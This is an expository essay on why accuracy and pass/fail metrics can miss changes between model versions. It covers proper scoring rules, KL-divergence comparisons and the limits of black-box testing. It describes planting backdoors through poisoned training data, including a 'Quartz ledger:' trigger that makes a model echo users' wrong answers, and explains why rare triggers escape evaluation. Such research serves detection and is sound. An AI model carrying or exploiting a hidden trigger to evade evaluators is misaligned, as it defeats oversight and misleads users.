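# Why thresholded evaluation metrics leave room for hidden model changes

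## What pass/fail, accuracy and top-1 scores record

A thresholded metric sorts each output of an AI model into one of a few verdicts, such as right or wrong, and then averages the results. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of test items on which a grader judges the model's answer correct. Most published scores for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are thresholded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) and found that nine grade each answer simply as right or wrong.

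Developers also use these scores to compare two versions of one model. A company may compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, train it further on new data, or replace it with an update. If the new version scores about as well as the earlier one (the reference model), the company will often treat the two as interchangeable. But a verdict records very little of what the model computed, so two versions can have the same score and still behave differently.

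Some of the possible differences matter for safety. One is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to a small fraction of the training examples and changing their answers, and the model still answers normally when the trigger is absent. Another is a latent disposition, a tendency that ordinary tests do not bring out and that can arise without anyone planting it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example of how a model responds to a user who is confident but wrong, which a test of plain questions does not measure.

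### From weights to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The model passes the text it has received through many layers of weights and ends with a list of numbers, the vector $h$, which stands for everything read so far. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has weights of its own, $w_i$ and $b_i$, and from these the model computes a raw score for that token, the logit:

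$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support system has read "refund order please" and has four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

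Almost no information has been lost up to this point. The log of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Only a constant added to every logit can't be recovered, and it would not have affected the output.

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the top-1 answer, the one with the highest probability, so the toy system always looks up the order. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same system looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and denies the request in about two. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. The leading option's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at 2.0. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats for the next token until the answer is complete.

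An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding (temperature zero), which is deterministic in theory. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that this happens because rounding errors build up differently depending on the hardware, the software and the batch of requests a server processes together. These errors are small, so they should matter mainly where two tokens are nearly tied.

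### Where the metric cuts the chain

A scorer reduces the model's text and the probabilities behind it to a pass or a fail. In the notation of Kübler and colleagues, a scoring criterion $L$ maps every output to 0 or 1, and accuracy is the average of $L$ over the test. Two outputs with the same value of $L$ count as the same.

In many multiple-choice tests the cut comes early, at the probabilities themselves. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, set out the steps:

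1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to each option, and convert it to a probability.
2. Drop the probability that the model gave to everything other than the listed options, and rescale the rest to add up to one.
3. Record a 1 if the correct option now has the largest share, and a 0 otherwise.

The second step, rescaling, discards how much probability the model put on the answer options in total. A model that puts 0.07 on the right option, 0.01 on each of three wrong ones, and 0.90 on text that doesn't answer the question has the same rescaled numbers as a model that puts 0.70 on the right option and 0.10 on each wrong one. The third step reduces those four numbers to one bit.

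Schaeffer and colleagues correlated models' scores on each question with the amount of training computation, within each of several model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they used log-probabilities, but for only 40% after the rescaling. Using accuracy lowered that share further, while using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome, barely changed it. So part of the drop in correlation occurs before any threshold is applied. These results concern how scores follow scale, though, and a score that follows scale poorly might still reveal a difference between two versions of one model.

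A top-1 score counts an item as right when the top-1 answer is the correct one. A top-k score is more lenient and counts the item as right when the correct answer is among the k most probable. (Top-k sampling is something else, a decoder setting that limits the random draw to the k most probable tokens.)

When a model writes out its answer, exact-match scoring requires the text, or a part extracted from it, to be identical to a reference answer. Pass/fail scoring runs a check on the answer. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the model's patch passes if the code passes unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Evaluators often use a second language model to grade answers that no simple check can handle.

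These choices can affect a score more than the model does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from the output. One model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0.232 to 0.566, although every token of its output was the same. This result is for one model on one task, but the increase was larger than any effect of compression in the same study.

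Evaluators who sample several answers to each question also need a rule for combining the results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a task on each independent attempt. Its expected average score is 0.20. Under pass@5, which counts the task as solved if any of five attempts passes, the expected score is 0.67. If at least three of the five must pass, the expected score is 0.06.

### Three kinds of unseen change

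**Probabilities move and the verdict stays.** A model answers a question with four options, of which the first is correct, and gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. After an update the probabilities are 0.40, 0.38, 0.11 and 0.11. The top-1 answer is still the first option and the verdict is still "right". Log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, has gone from 0.36 to 0.92. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, would be zero if nothing had changed. Here it is

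$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.38} + 2\times 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.11} \approx 0.24$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The margin, the gap between the model's scores for its first and second choices, has shrunk from 1.95 to 0.05 logits. The first option's probability has fallen by 0.30 without changing the score, but if another 0.011 moved to the second option, the model would lose the whole item. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, Harrell objects to accuracy in general because a prediction that barely crosses the threshold changes the score on a test of N items by 1/N.

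Sampling would reveal this change, which evaluators miss when they record only the top-1 answer. If they sampled the answer 100 times at temperature 1, they would see about 70 right answers before the update and about 40 after it.

The grade on a question can stay the same even when the model's answer changes. A different wrong answer may replace the first, or a confident falsehood may replace "I don't know". The nine right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues identified give no credit for "I don't know", so it scores zero, the same as a falsehood.

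**Changed verdicts can cancel out in the average.** If a model update turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right on a test of 1,000 questions, accuracy stays the same, but 100 items are flips, meaning their verdicts differ between the two versions. If $b$ of $N$ items go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by $(b-c)/N$, which is zero here, while the flip rate is $(b+c)/N$, or 10%. The model might have lost 50 questions about drug doses and gained 50 about football. Comparing the two lists of verdicts is enough to find the flips, without the model's probabilities. Singh found 145 comparisons of real models with identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the models differed on which items they got right.

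**The model's behavior changes only on inputs outside the test.** *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that learns to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. An attacker then adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start of some training examples and changes their target answers to whatever the user suggested. When the backdoor works, the model follows the user's wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase is present. Its accuracy on prompts without the phrase stays at about 0.88, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the problem.

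In the pure form of this case, every probability on every test question stays the same, so log loss on the test is unchanged and the KL divergence there is exactly zero. No score computed from the model's outputs on those questions can reveal the change. Real training may well have side effects, because it alters weights that the model also uses for ordinary questions. A backdoor might then leave traces in the probabilities on those questions, too small to change any verdict. Only experiments can show whether it does so reliably enough to help detect it.

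### Why evaluators use verdicts all the same

A program can apply thresholded metrics to thousands of answers at little cost and in the same way for every model. Scale and consistency are the two advantages named in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Most people also understand "83% of questions right", while few could interpret "a mean log loss of 0.92". Outsiders can even score a model whose provider does not release its probabilities, because these metrics need only the text of the answer.

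Another reason to use pass/fail scores is that correct free text and code can be written in many ways. The probability a model assigns to one reference wording is a poor measure of how likely it is to answer correctly in other words. Unit tests avoid this problem for code because they check what the program does when run, however it is written.

Often the pass/fail result is also what the user wants to know. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss a technique for finding which parts of a network produce a given behaviour by copying internal values from one run of the model into another. For exploratory work they recommend continuous measures, such as the difference between two logits, because accuracy and rank don't change when a large effect crosses no threshold. But they also grant that whether the model gets the question right is, in a sense,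 what people care about. KL divergence has the opposite fault of picking up a lot of variation that may not matter to anyone. For example, it registers a change when a model starts opening its replies with "Sure" instead of "Certainly", though users lose nothing.

The International Network's guide warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily. The guide deals mostly with capability (what a model can do) and leaves out tests of propensity (what a model tends to do, including its latent dispositions).

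### Thresholding and coverage

What an evaluator would have to keep in order to notice a change depends on its kind:

| Change | Accuracy | Verdict on each item | Probabilities on each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question goes from (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.38, 0.11, 0.11) | Same | Same | Different |
| 50 questions lost, 50 gained | Same | 100 differ | Different |
| New behaviour only after a trigger phrase (pure case) | Same | Same | Same |

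For the first two rows, the evaluator can keep the same questions, store more about each answer and compare it with the reference model's. Part of this remedy is to use strictly proper scoring rules, whose expected loss is lowest only for the true distribution. Mean log loss can still stay level while the losses on single items move in opposite directions. Averaging the KL divergence between the two models' answer distributions avoids this problem, because KL divergence is never negative and so differences on separate items cannot cancel.

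The case in the third row requires different questions, and it is not obvious which ones. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Better statistics can improve the estimate of the second, but they do not help with a trigger phrase that an attacker chose because no ordinary question would contain it.

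If harmful changes usually alter a model's probabilities on ordinary questions, the main weakness is the accuracy metric, and comparing log-probabilities would reveal much of what it misses. But a finer score on the same test would help little if harmful changes can leave those probabilities the same. We need evidence to determine how much of the risk comes from thresholding and how much from the test's limited coverage.

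## What each scoring rule determines about a model's predictions

A scoring rule grades a stated probability distribution against the actual outcome. If many distributions tie for the best expected grade, an evaluator who uses the rule can't tell them apart, no matter which questions the test contains or how many.

Let $q$ be the true distribution over the possible answers and $p$ the distribution that the model gives. A rule written as a loss assigns the number $L(p,i)$ when answer $i$ turns out to be correct, and lower is better. Its expected value is

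$$L(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\,L(p,i)$$

When a model predicts text, $q$ is how often each token follows the preceding text. For an exam question with one right answer, $q$ puts all its probability on that answer, but the answer can still be uncertain to a model that cannot distinguish between questions. If the model gives the same output for ten questions, and the right answer is A for six of them, then the accurate probability of A for the group is 0.6.

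### What a loss elicits

Theorists classify losses by the property of the true distribution that a model should report to minimize its expected loss. They say that the loss elicits that property. For example, squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median (Frongillo and Kash, 2018, *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*).

Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is one minus accuracy. The expected loss from reporting answer $r$ is $1-q_r$, so the best report is the most probable answer, called the mode. Zero-one loss therefore elicits only the mode.

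*An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2022) defines the level set of a report as the set of true distributions for which that report is optimal. Under zero-one loss, the level set of answer 1 contains every distribution in which no other answer is more probable.

With three answers, every distribution is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one answer, and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Lines from the centre to the midpoints of the sides cut the triangle into three equal kites, which are the level sets. The kite for answer 1 has corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 0, 1/2).

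All the output distributions inside one of these kites get the same top-1 score whichever answer is correct, so the score doesn't determine which of them the model produced.

Predictions in the same kite share a top-1 answer but can be far apart in total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and it equals the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. Its maximum is 1, and the distance from the corner (1, 0, 0) to the centre is 2/3. With $m$ possible answers, the corresponding distance is $1-1/m$, which is 0.99998 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A model could therefore go from near certainty to a nearly uniform distribution over tokens and keep its top-1 answer.

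Some features of a distribution cannot be elicited directly with any loss. Frongillo and Kash give a known condition that a feature's level sets must be convex. If one report is best for two distributions, it must also be best for any mixture of them, because the expected loss under a mixture is the same mixture of the two expected losses. Variance fails this condition because an outcome that is certain to be −1 and one that is certain to be 1 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 1. One can instead elicit the whole distribution and compute the variance from it.

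### Losses that elicit the whole distribution

A loss is proper if reporting the true distribution $q$ is never worse on average than reporting another distribution $p$, so that $L(q,q)\le L(p,q)$ for all $p$ and $q$. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $p=q$. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives these definitions with the sign reversed because it treats scores as rewards.

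Log loss is strictly proper. Its excess over the best achievable value is

$$L(p,q)-L(q,q)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

so it is enough to show that this KL divergence is positive unless $p=q$. The proof uses the fact that $\ln x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. Summing over the answers with $q_i>0$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}\le\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right)=\sum_i p_i-1\le 0$$

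The divergence is therefore never negative. It is zero only if $p_i=q_i$ for every answer that can occur. In that case, the probabilities $p_i$ of those answers add up to one, so $p_i=0$ for every other answer.

For the Brier score, the excess is the squared distance $\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$, which is also zero only at the truth.

Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference from zero-one loss using the shape of the function that gives the lowest achievable expected loss for each $q$. A regular loss is proper when this function is concave, and strictly proper when it is strictly concave. For log loss, the function is the entropy of $q$, which forms a smooth dome over the triangle. For zero-one loss, it is $1-\max_i q_i$, which forms a pyramid with three flat faces, one above each kite, and the best report is the same for every $q$ under a given face.

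Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever the probability of disease exceeds a threshold $c$, where the penalty is $c$ for needless treatment and $1-c$ for a missed case. Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by Schervish showing that proper losses for yes/no questions are in effect weighted sums of such penalties over all thresholds between 0 and 1. A proper loss is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight.

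- Zero-one loss puts all the weight on $c=0.5$.
- The Brier score spreads it evenly.
- Log loss weights each threshold by $1/(c(1-c))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

If a model's probability for "yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, it crosses 30% of the thresholds included in the Brier score but not 0.5, the only threshold used for accuracy.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue on these decision-theoretic grounds that evaluators should measure forecast quality across thresholds. They reviewed practice at three machine-learning conferences and found that most evaluations used a fixed threshold or a top-K metric.

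### One truth and three reports

Suppose the true distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). One model predicts this distribution exactly, a hedging model predicts (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), and an overconfident model predicts (1, 0, 0).

| Report | Top-1 accuracy | Expected probability on the correct answer | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.898 | 0.54 |
| Hedging (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.6 | 0.336 | 1.091 | 0.661 |
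| Overconfident (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | infinite | 0.8 |

Higher is better in the two middle columns, and lower is better in the last two. All three predictions have the same accuracy because they are in the same kite. The true probabilities get the best log loss and the best Brier score.

The linear score is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. Its expected value, $\sum_i q_i p_i$, is largest when $p$ puts everything on the most probable answer, so the overconfident report scores best and the rule penalises a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. Gneiting and Raftery give it as an example of a rule that looks sensible but is improper.

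AI evaluators use the linear score more often than they name it. If an evaluator samples one answer at temperature 1 and grades it right or wrong, the chance that it is right equals the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Average accuracy over such samples therefore estimates the linear score. This sampling can reveal that a model has changed, but as a measure of quality, the average favours overconfidence wherever the truth is uncertain. That bias matters more when developers use such scores as rewards in training.

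The overconfident model's log loss is infinite because the model gives zero probability to answers that are correct 40% of the time. *SLEP025* (Lorentzen, 2025) mentions this problem as one reason to prefer the Brier score. It proposed that scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, replace accuracy with a rescaled Brier score as the default score for classifiers, but the project rejected the proposal. In theory, softmax never produces an exact zero, so a language model's log loss stays finite, though one confident mistake can dominate an average.

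The two strictly proper losses agree on the ranking in the table, but they can disagree on other reports. A fourth report, (0.6, 0.399, 0.001), is nearly right except that it almost rules out an answer that is correct one time in ten. Its Brier score is 0.560, better than the hedging report's 0.661, but its log loss is 1.273, worse than the hedging report's 1.091. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that such disagreements between proper scores persist even with infinite data. Someone worried about a model treating a real possibility as negligible has a reason to choose log loss.

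### Is accuracy improper?

Top-1 accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Whatever a model reports, its expected accuracy is the true probability of its top answer, and no answer has a higher true probability than the mode. A model that reports the truth has the mode as its top answer, so nothing can beat it, although many other reports tie with it. (When several answers tie for the top, Gneiting and Raftery divide the credit among them, and the result still holds.)

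Many writers nevertheless call accuracy improper. Harrell's 2017 blog post *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* originally called it "an improper scoring rule". The current text calls it "not a strictly proper scoring rule", but the title still includes the word "Improper".

Harrell's main example has 400 simulated people whose chance of an outcome depends on both age and sex. The most accurate of the models Harrell fitted left sex out, even though a likelihood test showed that sex mattered. Accuracy is so coarse that, on 400 cases, chance can hide a real effect, which is a good argument against choosing models by accuracy. But the example doesn't show that accuracy is improper. With unlimited data, other models could match the correct model's accuracy but not exceed it, because no way of choosing yes or no is right more often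 than picking the answer with the larger true probability.

Kolassa (2018), answering the forum question *is accuracy an improper scoring rule in a binary classification setting*, says that accuracy isn't a scoring rule at all, because it evaluates answers rather than probabilities. It becomes one only when someone adds a rule for turning probabilities into answers. Another answer in the same thread shows that the added rule can make accuracy improper. Suppose a forecast counts as "yes" only if it is at least 0.6, and the true probability is 0.55. An honest forecast of 0.55 then counts as "no" and is right 45% of the time, while a false report of 0.65 counts as "yes" and is right 55% of the time. For a yes/no question, accuracy with equal penalties for both kinds of mistake is proper only at a threshold of 0.5.

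Strictly proper losses can grade a wrong top answer above a right one. The hedging report has a Brier score of 0.653 when the first answer is correct. A report of (0.51, 0.49, 0) scores 0.520 when the second answer is correct, which is better because lower is better, even though its top answer is wrong. In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) works out how large a penalty for wrong top answers would prevent this. With three answers, any penalty above 1/6 is enough.

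Adding such a penalty means adding a multiple of zero-one loss to the Brier score. The sum remains strictly proper because the true probabilities minimise both expected losses and are the only minimum of the expected Brier score. Ahmadian shows that ties need care and that breaking them in a fixed order is sufficient. An evaluator can therefore report the Brier score and zero-one loss separately or as a sum without creating conflicting incentives. If zero-one loss were improper, as the linear score is, the sum could reward dishonest reports.

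### What strict propriety leaves open

Strict propriety determines which report is best. It says much less about two reports that are both imperfect, as real models' reports are.

Suppose two answers are equally likely to be correct. One model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Both models have a log loss of 0.780, a Brier score of 0.58 and an accuracy of 50%, but they rank the two answers in opposite order. The KL divergence between their predictions is 0.34 nats.

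Such ties are unavoidable because a single number removes only one dimension of freedom. Inside the triangle, reports with the same expected Brier score lie on a circle around the truth, and reports with the same expected log loss lie on an oval. These curves constrain the report much more tightly than the kite does, since a curve has no area. But a distribution over 50,000 tokens has 49,999 dimensions, and knowing its expected log loss leaves 49,998 of them free.

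When each question has a known right answer, log loss depends only on the probability the model gives that answer, not on how it divides the rest among the wrong answers. The distributions (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same log loss if the first answer is correct. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.18 and 0.12, but moving the 0.3 to a different wrong answer would not change the first score.

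AI developers have recently been debating a related limit of loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that they compare models by perplexity, the exponential of average log loss on text. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier.

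These cases are weaker evidence than they seem that models with equal loss can behave differently, because the losses are those of the base models. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so much of the difference came from a stage of training that the loss did not measure. The cases are still useful to someone monitoring a model, because they show that a loss measured before an update can't contain information about the update.

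### How much a near-optimal loss guarantees

Ties become less important as models approach the optimum, because the curve of equal loss shrinks towards the truth. Pinsker's inequality puts a number on this. If $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

To prove it, sort the answers into two groups, those to which $q$ gives more probability than $p$ and all the rest. Let $a$ and $b$ be the total probabilities that $q$ and $p$ give to the first group, so that $\mathrm{TV}=a-b$. Merging answers into groups never increases KL divergence, so it is enough to show that

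$$a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\ge 2(a-b)^2$$

The two sides are equal when $b=a$. The derivative with respect to $b$ of the left side minus the right is

$$(b-a)\left(\frac{1}{b(1-b)}-4\right)$$

Since $b(1-b)$ is at most 1/4, the second bracket is never negative. So the difference between the two sides can't shrink as $b$ moves away from $a$ in either direction, and the inequality holds.

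Suppose a model's average log loss is 0.01 nats above the optimum. Its average KL divergence from the truth is then 0.01, so by Pinsker's inequality and the concavity of the square root, its average total variation distance from the truth is at most $\sqrt{0.005}\approx0.07$. The probability it assigns to any set of answers is therefore within about 0.07 of the true probability on average. Two models with this loss are within about 0.14 of each other on average.

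That is a real guarantee, of a kind that no accuracy score can give. But it is weaker than it sounds, for three reasons.

The bound applies to an average over inputs. A model could be perfect on 99% of questions and, on the remaining 1%, give a probability of 0.37 to an answer that is certainly correct. Its average excess would still be 0.01 nats. If the errors were confined to rarer inputs, they could be even worse without raising that average.

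A bound on excess log loss also limits differences in probability, but not ratios. If the true rate of some behaviour is 1 in 10,000 and the model's rate is 1 in 100, the excess, which equals the KL divergence, is about 0.0095 nats. A limit of 0.01 nats would therefore allow a hundredfold increase in destructive commands, for example, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

Developers usually quote loss per token, but divergence adds up along an answer. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens. Pinsker's bound on the total variation distance for the whole answer is then 1, which is the largest value that distance can take, so the bound rules nothing out.

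A more basic difficulty is that evaluators rarely know the excess. Expected log loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus the excess, which is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. A test measures only the sum, and nobody knows the entropy of natural text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* treats a model's average log loss as an upper bound on that entropy, and the loss alone can provide no more than a bound. A loss of 2.00 nats per token might consist of 1.99 nats of entropy and 0.01 of excess, or of 1.50 and 0.50.

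Exam questions with a single right answer are an exception because their entropy is zero, so the whole loss is excess. But current models rarely get within 0.01 nats of zero loss on a test hard enough to be useful, and many different sets of predictions can produce a loss of 0.5 nats.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

When two models take the same test, the unknown entropy cancels. If $r$ is the reference model's distribution and $p$ the changed model's, the difference in expected log loss is

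$$L(p,q)-L(r,q)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

This shows whether the new model is closer to the truth than the old one. It doesn't show how far apart the models are, because the terms can cancel.

Replacing $q$ with $r$ solves the problem. The evaluator treats the reference model's distribution as if it were the truth and asks how well the new model predicts it. The excess loss is then

$$L(p,r)-L(r,r)=\sum_i r_i\ln\frac{r_i}{p_i}=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$$

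The theory of proper scores still applies in full, but the evaluator can now compute every term because none depends on an unknown entropy. The best possible score is zero, which only an unchanged distribution achieves. If the average divergence on a set of prompts is 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the average change in the probability of any kind of answer to those prompts to 0.07.

A multiple-choice question about a drug dose might offer four options: the right dose, one slightly too low, one far too low, and one ten times too high. If an update changes the model's probabilities for them from (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.70, 0.01, 0.01, 0.28), the top answer is still right, the log loss is still 0.357, and the Brier score is still 0.169. But the probability of the dangerous overdose has risen from 1% to 28%, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.90 nats. Scoring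 against the label with accuracy, log loss or the Brier score doesn't reveal this change, even though the last two are strictly proper.

The comparison needs no labels, so an evaluator can run it on prompts that have no single right answer, such as requests for advice. The evaluator can sum over all the options when answers are short, or sample answers from the reference model when they are long and average $\ln r(y)-\ln p(y)$, where $r(y)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the other model give to the whole answer $y$. The comparison requires both models' probabilities for the same text.

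The direction of the comparison also matters, because $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$ generally differ. Estimating $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$ uses samples from the reference model $r$, so it mostly tests whether the new model $p$ has kept the old behaviour. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$ is better for finding new behaviour, because it uses samples from the new model and measures how improbable they are under the reference model. If an update raises the rate of some action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$ is 0.0095 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$ is 0.036, almost four times as large. Evaluators should compute both when they have the resources.

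KL divergence can't show whether a change is an improvement, because a model diverges from its reference both when it learns to correct an old mistake and when it learns a new one. One sensible procedure is to rank the prompts by divergence and have people, or a grader with labels, examine those at the top. In the drug-dose example, that would lead a reviewer straight to the question on which all three label-based scores stayed the same.

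## Changes on inputs that tests rarely sample

If a model changes only on rare inputs, its average score barely moves, whichever scoring rule the evaluator uses. Suppose that one input in a million contains a trigger, and that on those inputs the changed model gives the right answer a probability of only $10^{-9}$. Its log loss there is $\ln 10^9\approx 20.7$ nats, where before it was close to zero. The average over all inputs rises by

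$$10^{-6}\times 20.7\approx 0.00002\ \text{nats}$$

Log loss is strictly proper, so the changed model has a worse expected loss, but the difference is too small to notice. The Brier score changes even less. It can't exceed 2 on any item, so its average rises by at most 0.000002.

A rise of 0.00002 nats would be too small to detect in any ordinary test. If losses on single questions have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average over 10,000 questions has a standard error of 0.01, which is 500 times larger than the rise. Comparing the model with its reference question by question removes most of that noise, and a trigger in the test would then stand out because its loss would be about 20 nats higher than before. But 10,000 questions from the same source have only a 1% chance of containing a trigger.

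### How many tests it takes

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs contain the trigger and the evaluator draws $m$ inputs independently. Each draw misses the trigger with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the chance that all of them miss it is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\approx e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

If a trigger appears in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, a 95% chance of sampling it at least once requires about $(\ln 20)/\varepsilon\approx 3/\varepsilon$ random tests. That is about 30,000 tests for a trigger in one input in 10,000, and three million for a trigger in one in a million.

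By the same formula, if a model fails none of $m$ tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about $3/m$. For 1,000 tests the bound is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million requests a day.

This arithmetic optimistically assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as real use, that the model fails every time the trigger appears, and that the grader notices. If the model fails on only one triggered input in ten, the evaluator needs ten times as many tests. If an attacker picks a phrase that no ordinary question contains, $\varepsilon$ is effectively zero and more questions of the same kind won't help. Random prompts wouldn't help much either, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance that one starts with a particular three-token phrase is about 1 in $10^{14}$.

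### Limits on testing from outputs alone

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) turns the sampling argument into a lower bound on the error of any estimate of deployment risk. Srivastava considers what he calls latent context conditioning, in which the model computes a hidden yes/no variable from each input and behaves unsafely when the variable is "yes". The variable is "yes" on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs but on at least a larger share $\delta$ of deployment inputs. This can happen without an attacker, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car that is tested on few snowy roads but whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

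Let $L$ be the difference in average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs where the variable is "yes" and inputs where it is "no". A passive tester draws $m$ inputs from the test distribution and sees only the outputs. Consider a safe model and an unsafe one whose deployment risks differ by $\delta L$. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ the test contains no trigger, and then the two models produce the same results. No estimate can be close to both risks at once. Srivastava shows that for at least one of the two models the expected error is at least

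$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, $\delta=0.1$, $L=1$ and 100,000 tests, that comes to about 0.023, a large error when the true risk is 0 for one model and 0.1 for the other.

An adaptive tester can choose each input based on earlier answers. To handle this, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random hash function, so that every new input has probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, however the tester chooses it. The bound becomes $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, which is much weaker than the first. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the guaranteed error is at most 0.00000025, because the triggers are on average as rare in deployment as in testing. To make them common in deployment but still impossible to find, Srivastava has to assume that someone in the deployment environment holds a cryptographic secret that the tester lacks.

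The bounds also assume that the safe and unsafe models have identical output distributions on every input without a trigger, so a better scoring rule can't help distinguish them on those inputs. Srivastava says these are worst-case constructions, which don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

The bounds don't apply to a tester who can read the hidden variable from the model's internals, even imperfectly. But Srivastava's theorem for this case requires a sample of deployment inputs, and a tester with that sample could also run the model on it and grade the answers.

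### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who receives one particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class of functions.
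2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ at $x^*$, but it may disagree with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and must tell which.

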